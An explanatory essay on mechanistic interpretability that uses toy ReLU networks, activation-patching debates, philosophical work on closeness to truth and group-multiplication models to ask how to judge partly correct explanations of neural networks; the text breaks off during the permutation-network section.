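# How to judge a partly correct explanation of a neural network

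## What does an explanation of a network's mechanism claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and try to state the steps that lead from an input to an output. They often call this reverse engineering, by analogy with working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The analogy is slightly imperfect because a neural network never had source code. Its developers chose a structure and a training procedure, and training produced the rest.

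In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) split the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposals. They criticize researchers for commonly treating the proposals as conclusions. The field also does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). In practice, a published explanation makes several claims at once, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

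### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in a series of steps called layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. A layer is made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

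Without the nonlinear function, the layers would together compute a single weighted sum, however many there were. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, defines it as ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−4) = 0.

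Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its workings in terms of a residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position. Each layer adds to that list:

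new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head works out how much weight to give the other positions, then brings over a mixture of what it finds there. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works within one position, using a layer of neurons like those described above. Since every component only adds to the stream, its final state is the starting values plus the sum of everything the heads and blocks have contributed. That is a great convenience to anyone who wants to know what one component did. (The sum leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately absorbed into its neighbours.)

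At the end, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the data. For a language model, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 on it, and one that gives it ½ has a loss of about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but it doesn't directly push the model to reach its answers by steps that a person would find natural.

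Researchers who think they have found the components responsible for some behaviour call them, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

### Two ways to compute a maximum

Suppose a network has to output the larger of two numbers, a and b. Network A does it with a formula that appears in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026):

A = a + ReLU(b − a)

If b is larger, ReLU lets the difference through and the sum comes to b. If a is larger, ReLU gives zero and a stands. Network B starts from the midpoint instead:

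B = (a + b)/2 + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a)

At most one of B's two ReLU terms is above zero, and that term equals the gap between the numbers. Adding half the gap to the midpoint gives the larger number. For a = 3 and b = 7, Network A computes 3 + 4 and Network B computes 5 + 0 + 2. Both output 7, and they agree on every other pair, so checking outputs cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a researcher proposes that B "computes a difference and adds it to a". This account predicts every output correctly, and it is right that B uses a difference. The researcher can test the rest by setting the ReLU units to zero and running the network again, which is the simplest kind of ablation. If B added a difference to a, only a would remain, and the output would be 3. Network B instead gives 5, the midpoint. Network A does give 3, so the account describes A's mechanism rather than B's.

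The formula is short enough that anyone could have predicted the mistake by reading B's weights. Observing the ReLU(b − a) unit would not have revealed it, because the unit's activation is the same in both networks on every input. Someone who doesn't read the whole formula needs an intervention to find the error.

*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a version with three neurons, which in the present notation is ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a). The first two terms only carry a through the ReLU units, so this network adds a difference to a, just as Network A does. But zeroing all its ReLU units gives 0, whereas zeroing those in Network A gave 3. Someone who looked only at that result might conclude that the mechanism is new, but the steps are the same and only the parts that carry them out have changed. Zeroing only the difference unit, ReLU(b − a),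 gives 3 again.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical operations that carry out the algorithm. All three networks compute the same thing, but only A and the three-neuron network use the same algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, as the mistaken account of B always does, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's too.

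### Four claims in one explanation

A full explanation of Network A would claim that the ReLU unit matters to the output, that its activation represents the amount by which b exceeds a, that the network adds this amount to a, and that this sum is the entire output for every pair of numbers. Any of these claims could be false while others are true.

A claim about which components matter is a localisation claim. Many explanations stop there. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that a study can find a neuron with a causal effect on some behaviour without specifying what the neuron does. In their example, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, which suggested that those were the layers to edit to change a fact. But Hase and colleagues found that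 where a fact appears to be stored does not predict which layer is best to edit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises the result. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have assigned the layers the wrong operation. If so, the localisation claim could still be correct, but the account of what the layers do would be wrong.

What a component represents is a separate matter. Suppose we add a neuron to Network A that computes ReLU(a − b), and give its output a weight of zero. Its activation would show exactly how far a exceeds b, but deleting it would change nothing in the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, therefore say that a component represents something only if it carries information about it, the network uses that information, and inserting the activation from a different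 input can mislead the network. The added neuron fails the last two conditions.

Sharkey and colleagues would like a description of a component to cover both what causes it to activate and what its activation then does. For example, "it activates when b is larger than a, in proportion to the gap" is true of the unit ReLU(b − a) in both A and B, but A adds the whole activation to a, while B adds half of it to the midpoint.

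The account of B went wrong in its claim about how the network combines its parts. That claim and the claim about what the parts compute together make up an algorithm claim. An error here is more serious than a missing detail, because correcting it replaces the steps that were supposed to produce the answer. Conversely, a person could correctly describe the three-neuron network as adding a difference to *a*, but wrongly suppose that *a* reaches the output directly.

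There is some evidence that real networks vary in their parts in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) to track whether the number of ones seen so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carried the answer, meaning that swapping in those units' activations from another sequence would reliably swap the result. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

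They ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. The task was to finish sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, and each of the five others needed two. At a stricter threshold, the five differed from one another. These counts depend on the threshold and do not establish that the models use different algorithms, but they do make it risky to assume that a list of important components from one model applies to a very similar model.

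The remaining claim is about scope, meaning which inputs the explanation holds for and how much of the output it accounts for. "The network outputs b" perfectly describes all three maximum networks if b is larger in every test case. In a more realistic example, Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher may correctly find that an MLP retrieves facts about Paris but not know whether other components also do this. If they do, the explanation can still be true except for any suggestion that it is complete.

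One measure they propose for this is behavioural coverage, the fraction of inputs on which intervening on the named components shifts the result by at least some chosen amount. In the toy networks, if a and b come at random from the same range and the chosen amount is tiny, zeroing the ReLU units changes A's output about half the time, because the unit is already at zero whenever a is larger. It changes B's output almost always. Even so, the correct accounts of A and B are equally complete. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the mechanism, and the same caution applies to scores such as loss recovered, which measure how much of a model's performance an account preserves.

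### Observing and intervening

In both A and B, one neuron has an incoming weight of −1 from a and +1 from b. This pattern is visible in the weights, but whether and how the rest of the network uses the resulting difference depends on other weights. In a toy network, a researcher can read those too. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can follow every route from a pattern to the output, so finding the pattern is a reason to suspect a mechanism but does not test the causal claim. Similarly, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that a behaviour does not necessarily depend on a component that is strongly active.

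*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence, using refusal of harmful requests as the example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because something earlier might drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they have a causal effect on refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that this still does not justify calling them *the* refusal mechanism, or assuming that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

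Observation alone is sometimes enough to tell two mechanisms apart. He and colleagues built two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had identical statistics at the delay they examined. Recording a single interior unit for about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network. But in another of their networks, which had two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of those units' reliabilities, so quite different mechanisms produced the same data, however long the recording. They could tell these mechanisms apart by setting one of the unrecorded units by hand once.

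The choice of intervention matters. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports the objection that zero is arbitrary and can push a model into a state far from any that occurs in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs. Resampling ablation uses the same component's activation on another input, which, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) argues, at least guarantees a naturally occurring value. Mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies across the chosen inputs, so whatever those inputs share, such as being English sentences, stays in place.

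Activation patching is the general technique of copying activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit for "Paris" rises, that component carries information that differs between the two landmarks. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry such information.

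The direction of copying determines what the experiment shows. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the normal run, which is the same as resampling ablation, shows which components the behaviour needs. Putting normal activations into the altered run shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can disagree. For example, two components might feed a third that responds only when both are right. Corrupting either one then breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the third component needs only one of the two to be right, corrupting only one has no effect, and restoring either is enough.

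Language models contain something like this second arrangement. When researchers ablate certain heads that copy a name to the output, backup heads take over part of the copying. These backups can make up for about 70% of the lost effect, according to a figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so an ablation may show less than a third of what a head normally contributes.

The maximum networks make the dependence on the replacement value easy to see. In every row below, the input is a = 3, b = 7, and all the ReLU units receive new values.

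| Values given to the ReLU units | Network A | Network B | Mistaken account of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| their own | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| zero | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| those from a = 2, b = 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| those from a = 7, b = 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

In the last row, B's output does not change, because its ReLU units together supply half the gap between the numbers and swapping the numbers leaves the gap the same. A researcher who tried only this replacement would learn that the account of B is mistaken, since it predicts 3. But she might also wrongly conclude that B's ReLU units play no part in the answer, although zeroing them shows that they do. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that patching detects only components that process what differs between the two runs, and that its results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested.

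A positive result can also be misleading. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, not the one that usually carries the feature. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found that several algorithms could pass the same causal tests on one network.

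## Can an explanation be partly right and still mostly wrong?

An explanation can be partly right and still mostly wrong. The mistaken account of Network B predicts every output and is right that B computes a difference, but it is wrong about how B gets from that difference to its answer. Missing a few components is a much less serious error, because the rest of the account may still be correct.

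### Five errors

Omission is usually the mildest fault in a partly correct explanation. Interpretability researchers have studied the neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, unusually closely. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors, which can't be found by examining neurons one at a time. They were found using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features". This added to the list of curve detectors but did not by itself overturn what researchers had concluded about the neurons already on it.

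An explanation is imprecise when it describes a real component too loosely or too narrowly. In 2024 Anthropic extracted features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet and named one after the Golden Gate Bridge, the subject of the inputs that activated it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. The name is therefore accurate only for the strongest activations.

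An explanation may also identify the right parts but the wrong algorithm, as with Network B. This can happen when someone infers the algorithm from a single component. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can process nested brackets correctly even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random, so one layer's pattern is poor evidence of how the network matches brackets. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two teams proposed seemingly valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same group-multiplication model.

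Some explanations hold only on some inputs. Christopher Olah of Anthropic describes casually investigating how language models do arithmetic. He quickly found patterns and partial explanations when he looked only at arithmetic expressions. But these explanations failed on the full range of training text, because the components were also doing other things, and often mainly those.

The last error, which led to a dispute, is to describe a pathway that an intervention can activate but that the model does not normally use.

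### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often suspect that a network stores a piece of information along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and not in any single neuron. In subspace patching they test this by copying only the value along that direction from another run. If h is the list of original activations, h′ the list from the other run, and v the direction scaled to length 1, the patched activations are

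h + (h′·v − h·v)v

where h·v measures how far h extends along v. An algorithm can search for a direction that makes the patch have the desired effect.

In late 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't use. A network with three hidden neurons can show how. For an input x, the neurons take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

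We now patch along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched along the direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes exactly as it would if the direction carried x, but the third neuron has not changed. The patch takes the difference between the runs from the first neuron and adds half of it to the second, which activates a dormant path to the output. Patching either of those neurons alone would not have changed the output.

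Makelov and his co-authors found a real case of this illusion in GPT-2 small, when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching a direction in one MLP layer changed which name the model favoured, but the effect largely disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that the next weights discard. They presented another direction in the same model as a success, and did not conclude that subspace patching always fails. They also connected the illusion to fact editing, where editing a layer can change a fact even if that layer did not store it.

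Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations could also meet it. A test based on it, they argued, would reject explanations that Makelov and his co-authors considered sound. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated, but credited the examples with pushing the field forward.

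Both sides have a point. If a network spreads information over many neurons, a good direction may well include some that have no effect downstream, so finding them is only weak evidence of a problem. In the toy network, the stronger evidence is that the patch sets the second neuron to 2, a value it never takes in normal use. In 2025 Satchel Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who had also signed the reply, distinguished interventions that push a network into unusual but harmless states from those that activate hidden pathways. The worry about dormant pathways therefore remains, but it applies only to some interventions, so each one has to be checked.

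### Partial and fundamental errors

An error is partial if correcting it adds to the account or makes it more precise but keeps the main causal steps from the parts to the output, and fundamental if correcting it replaces those steps. The missing curve detectors are a partial error. The account of Network B contains a fundamental error, as would any claim that the toy network above carries x along the patched direction.

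The five errors do not fit neatly under these two headings. An omission, for example, can be fundamental even if correcting it only requires adding parts. Suppose a large network contains a copy of Network A, a second copy whose output it subtracts, and Network B. A researcher describes the first copy correctly and misses everything else. Her account predicts every output, but once she adds the missing parts, she finds that the two copies of A cancel and B supplies the whole answer. Her description of the first copy is still true, but her error is fundamental because her claim that those steps produce the output does not survive the correction.

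Whether an explanation has a scope error depends on how much the researcher claimed. If some components turn out to do mostly something else on other inputs, the claim "These components add numbers when the input is an arithmetic expression" may still be true, but "These are the model's addition components" is probably false.

Whether an error is partial or fundamental also depends on the explanation's level of description. Someone who overlooks the two ReLU units that carry *a* in the three-neuron maximum network has made a partial error if they were explaining the algorithm, but a fundamental one if they were explaining which units carry *a*.

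### An argument about skip-trigrams

Researchers have disagreed about how serious an error in one published explanation is. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described one-layer transformers without MLPs as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token. For example, if the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier, "mind" becomes more likely. They wrote that one could read the tables of these patterns directly from the weights.

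Shlegeris (2023), in *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, read this as a mathematical claim and gave a counterexample. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the last letter. Neither of the first two letters helps alone, because the answer depends on the pair.

Skip-trigrams can't do this if their contributions simply add up. Give each earlier letter a number for how strongly it favours T over F. The sums for A and C and for B and D have to be positive, so all four numbers together have a positive sum. But the sums for A and D and for B and C have to be negative, so the same four numbers have a negative sum. (A constant contribution from Q does not help, since it enters both totals equally.)

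A transformer with two attention heads can make the effect of C depend on whether B is present. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C and writes T, or to D and writes F. The second head does the reverse for texts that begin with B. This works because a head's attention weights always sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others.

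Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 work, welcomed the example in the comments but saw it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, which tend to bind to one another. A protein with a higher binding affinity can block another from binding, but that doesn't mean proteins have no binding affinities. He said he had known that skip-trigrams compete, though not that competition could produce this behaviour, and that he had not meant to claim they act independently.

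By the definitions above, they were judging different accounts. The account "The model adds up independent skip-trigrams" contains a fundamental error, because its rule for combining the parts is wrong. The account "The model has a table of affinities, and the entries compete for attention" still holds, and the counterexample makes it clearer. How much this matters in trained language models is an empirical question. Shlegeris could only report that some researchers had found a model "somewhat but not excellently" described by bigrams and skip-trigrams.

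Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that this standard description covers their behavior on only some inputs, citing results from causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by swapping in activations from inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. The results were probably those in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which tests a naive version of the induction hypothesis before refining it.

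Olah moderately disagreed. He said that misunderstanding what a neuron detects is a different problem from the neuron doing several unrelated things. If he had called a neuron a golden retriever detector and it turned out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog, he would have misunderstood what it detects, but the neuron would still do one thing. He thought the results mostly refined the description of induction heads and did not show that the heads do many unrelated things. The other participant conceded that the results probably did not bear on whether they do.

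Olah's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how serious a misdescription is. If later layers use the neuron only to detect that there is a dog in the picture, "floppy ears" makes the account more precise. But if the neuron was supposed to explain how the network tells golden retrievers from spaniels, the correction removes a step the explanation depends on, since both have floppy ears. The error is then fundamental, even though the neuron has only one job.

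The two sides also disagreed about scope. Shlegeris doubted that anyone could understand a model without reference to its inputs. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but switch off in Python code by attending to Python keywords, and this would not be obvious from its table of skip-trigrams. Olah agreed that data are useful, but he cares most about whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those studied, so he worries more about accounts that hold only on a narrow set of inputs than about incomplete accounts that hold everywhere. Similarly, a list of which proteins block which others in practice is simpler than a table of binding affinities, but only the table can be used to predict what happens in an unusual mixture.

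### Mostly by what measure?

Olah granted that induction heads might do other things, but argued that an attention head or neuron with one main function is good enough for many purposes, because interference from its other functions will be mild. A supposed detector of numbers divisible by seven would be much more worrying if it mostly did something else on a broader range of text, and activated even more strongly there. "Mostly" can mean several things here.

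- **Share of components.** Network B has three terms, the midpoint and two ReLU terms. The mistaken account describes one unit correctly, so it gets at most a third of them right.
- **Share of inputs.** The account predicts the right output every time, which gives it 100%.
- **Share of output effect.** Suppose nine attention heads each add 0.1 to a logit and a tenth adds 2.1. An account that covers only the nine heads describes 90% of the components and 30% of the effect. With negative contributions even this share becomes odd: if three heads add 4, −2 and 1, the first supplies 133% of the total.
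- **Share of structure explained.** The account posits two steps, computing a difference and adding it to *a*. One is right, which makes 50%, unless one describes the same procedure in three steps or in one.

The account scores zero on intervention results because its predictions for all three replacements in the earlier table were wrong. All of these scores are calculated correctly, but a paper that reported only one of them could make the account look excellent or hopeless.

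The share of structure seems closest to what people mean when they call an explanation "mostly right". But it is also the hardest to define, a problem philosophers encountered long before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

### Counting errors in the weather

Most past scientific theories are false, but some are clearly better than others, so Karl Popper wanted to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. His definition, from the early 1960s, compares the theories' logical consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and A also has either an extra true consequence or fewer false ones.

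In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory by this definition. Suppose A is false and has a true consequence t that B lacks. Since A is false, it has some false consequence f. Then "t and f" is a false consequence of A but not of B, since t doesn't follow from B.

Having fewer false consequences doesn't help either. Suppose A has a false consequence f, and B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The statement "if f then g" is true, because standard logic counts a conditional as true when its first part is false. B implies this statement because B implies g. A can't imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So A lacks a true consequence that B has.

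One alternative is to count mistakes. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy, windy" has one mistake and "cold, dry, still" has three, so the first description seems closer to the truth. Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

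| Description | Mistakes in hot, rainy, windy | Same description in the new terms | Mistakes in the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

"Cold, dry, still" is Minnesotan because hot and rainy are both false, so they agree. The ranking has reversed even though the descriptions are the same. The new terms are built out of the old ones, but that doesn't show they are artificial, because the old ones can be built out of the new ones in the same way. For example, weather is rainy if and only if it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

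Miller was writing about scientific theories, so applying his argument to neural networks is an inference. A researcher explaining a network chooses which variables to use, such as neurons, directions or sparse autoencoder features. Suppose a language model receives a sentence with a plural subject and a plural verb. One researcher describes the model's internal state by "subject is plural" and "verb is plural". Another uses "subject is plural" and "subject and verb agree". An account that gets only the subject wrong makes one error in the first vocabulary and two in the second, because it also implies that the subject and verb disagree. An account that gets both wrong makes two errors in the first vocabulary but one in the second, because it correctly implies that they agree. If nothing favours either vocabulary, there is no fact about which account contains fewer errors.

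Many philosophers think there is a reason to prefer one vocabulary over another. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and mark real similarities between things. On such a view, "rainy" can be more basic than "Minnesotan" even though each can be defined in terms of the other. Ilkka Niiniluoto, by contrast, accepted that closeness to the truth depends on which concepts are used, and that the choice of concepts depends on what the inquirer wants to know.

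Networks give us more grounds for choosing variables than the weather does. ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive 3 and −3, they output 3 and 0, and each output depends only on that neuron's own input. If we instead describe the two neurons by their sum and difference, the same step turns 0 and 6 into 3 and 3, and neither new value depends on its old value alone. This is a reason to treat neurons as the natural variables of an MLP layer. Leaving aside layer normalisation, the residual stream has no comparable step that acts on each of its numbers separately.

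Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, stated in terms of the internal structures it learned, which an analyst's account can match more or less closely. If they are right, the correct terms for an explanation come from the model, and the analyst has to discover them. Interventions might help with this. If the model has a separate variable for agreement, an analyst should be able to change that variable alone and see later steps respond as they would to a real disagreement between subject and verb.

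This seems to be the best reply to Miller, but it is incomplete. InceptionV1 has curve detectors that nobody could find among its neurons, which shows that neurons are not always the most informative variables, even in a layer where ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the discussion of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a commenter suggested that researchers had misread a small attention model because they kept thinking in skip-trigrams, which came naturally to them but did not fit how the model worked. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah raises the possibility that current analyses are missing some of the fundamental units. The subspace dispute was about whether a successful intervention shows that the model uses the variable the researcher chose.

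It is safer to compare what rival explanations predict for the same physical change to the network, such as setting a given neuron to zero, because those predictions don't change when someone renames the variables. Researchers still have to decide which changes to try and how much each should count, so a single percentage will depend partly on their judgement of what matters.

### Sketches of a mechanism

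An explanation can avoid errors by leaving things out. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), distinguishes a mechanism sketch from an ideally complete description of a mechanism. A sketch has gaps, often hidden by what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which indicate that something happens but not how. A complete description would include all the parts, activities and organisation relevant to the phenomenon, but Craver does not require any other details. Most explanations lie between the two.

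He separates how complete an account is from whether it describes how the mechanism could work or how it actually works. "Network B uses the difference between its inputs to produce the larger one" is true, but it is a sketch because it leaves out how the network uses the difference. "Network B adds the difference to *a*" includes that step but is false. The more complete account is the less accurate one, so completeness can't serve as a measure of correctness.

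Craver discusses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which predicted the shape of a nerve impulse from changes in how easily ions cross the cell membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley had a rough picture of what in the membrane might cause those changes, but warned that the success of the equations was not evidence for it. Researchers later explained much of the cause by studying ion channels. The same caution applies to a circuit diagram with an arrow labelled "processes the subject". If someone later works out what the processing is, the diagram may turn out to be a good sketch, or it may have hidden the only step that needed explaining.

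### Choosing between imperfect explanations

If researchers can't count errors neutrally, they need another way to choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They require any mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to give a chain of causes. Among explanations that meet both requirements, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

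Accuracy, in their terms, is the probability an explanation assigns to the data it was built to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that were not available at the time. The mistaken account of Network B is accurate, but it is not fruitful once the new data include interventions.

Being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score,

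hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E and k(E) its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. One could rescue the account of B by adding "except that the output is 5 when the ReLU units are set to zero", but the next intervention would need another exception. The midpoint formula gets all of them right without any change.

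They also value explanations that account for several observations together, which they call co-explanation and measure as

log [P(all the data | E) ÷ product of P(each data point | E)]

For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Under this hypothesis, each toss has a ½ probability of landing heads, but two heads in a row also have a probability of ½, rather than the ¼ they would have if the tosses were independent. The ratio is 2, so the hypothesis scores one bit (log base 2) for linking the tosses. A list of separate facts about separate components scores no bits for linking them.

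By these standards, circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits for related tasks share parts. Sparse autoencoders make it too easy to adjust an explanation after the fact. Some of their features have little effect on what the model does, which makes them close to free parameters, and researchers can often improve the fit by adding more features without a clear reason.

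Simplicity is hard to measure. The obvious measure is the number of entities in an explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is not always clear what counts as an entity, and that a count treats complicated and simple entities alike. This is Miller's problem again, since a change of variables can change the count. They prefer description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation given some background theory. In earlier work on sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that replacing a count of active features with description length helped to avoid splitting one feature needlessly into many, and gave a principled way to choose how many features to allow. Description length still depends on the background theory, and the field has not agreed on a measure.

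Their argument that these virtues point towards the truth comes from the philosophy of science. It would be good to test this more directly by having people score rival explanations of networks whose algorithms are known in advance, and seeing how often the true explanation scores highest.

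## Why did three teams explain the same network differently?

In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, trained to multiply permutations, and explained it in three different ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied their set-up and concluded that the network sorts permutations into classes called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then argued that both teams had found something true about individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

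This network should be among the easiest to explain, because the task has a complete mathematical theory, there are only 14,400 possible inputs, and the network has one hidden layer.

### Multiplying permutations

Suppose three objects sit in places 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to rearrange them, including leaving everything where it is. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same result as one of the six. Here xy means "do y, then x", and the order matters. If x swaps places 1 and 2 and y swaps places 2 and 3, then xy sends the object in place 1 to place 2, but yx sends it to place 3.

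A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the set. When combining more than two elements in a given order, the result must not depend on how they are bracketed. One element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call the group of all permutations of n objects Sₙ. S₃ has six elements, and S₅, which all three teams studied, has 120.

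The network receives two permutations x and y from S₅ and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers. It trains on 40% of the pairs. Typically it memorises those first and only much later gets the other pairs right, a pattern called grokking. Each of its 128 hidden neurons has one number L(x) for every left permutation and one number R(y) for every right permutation, and computes

activation = ReLU(L(x) + R(y))

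The neuron then multiplies its activation by an output weight U(z) and adds the result to the logit of each answer z. Some versions of the network also add a bias, a fixed amount for each answer. An explanation therefore has to account for each neuron's three lists of 120 numbers, and for how the 128 neurons together pick out the right answer.

### The part everyone agrees on

You can build any permutation from swaps of two objects. There are many ways to do this, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. Even permutations have sign +1 and odd ones have sign −1, and the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

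In the simplest neuron that Stander and colleagues describe, L(x) is the sign of x and R(y) is minus the sign of y.

| x | y | L(x) | R(y) | Sum | Activation | Product xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | odd |
| odd | odd | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | even |

The product is odd whenever the neuron fires, but when it doesn't fire, the product is even in only two cases out of three, because ReLU turns the −2 into zero. A second neuron with the signs of L and R reversed fires only in the third case.

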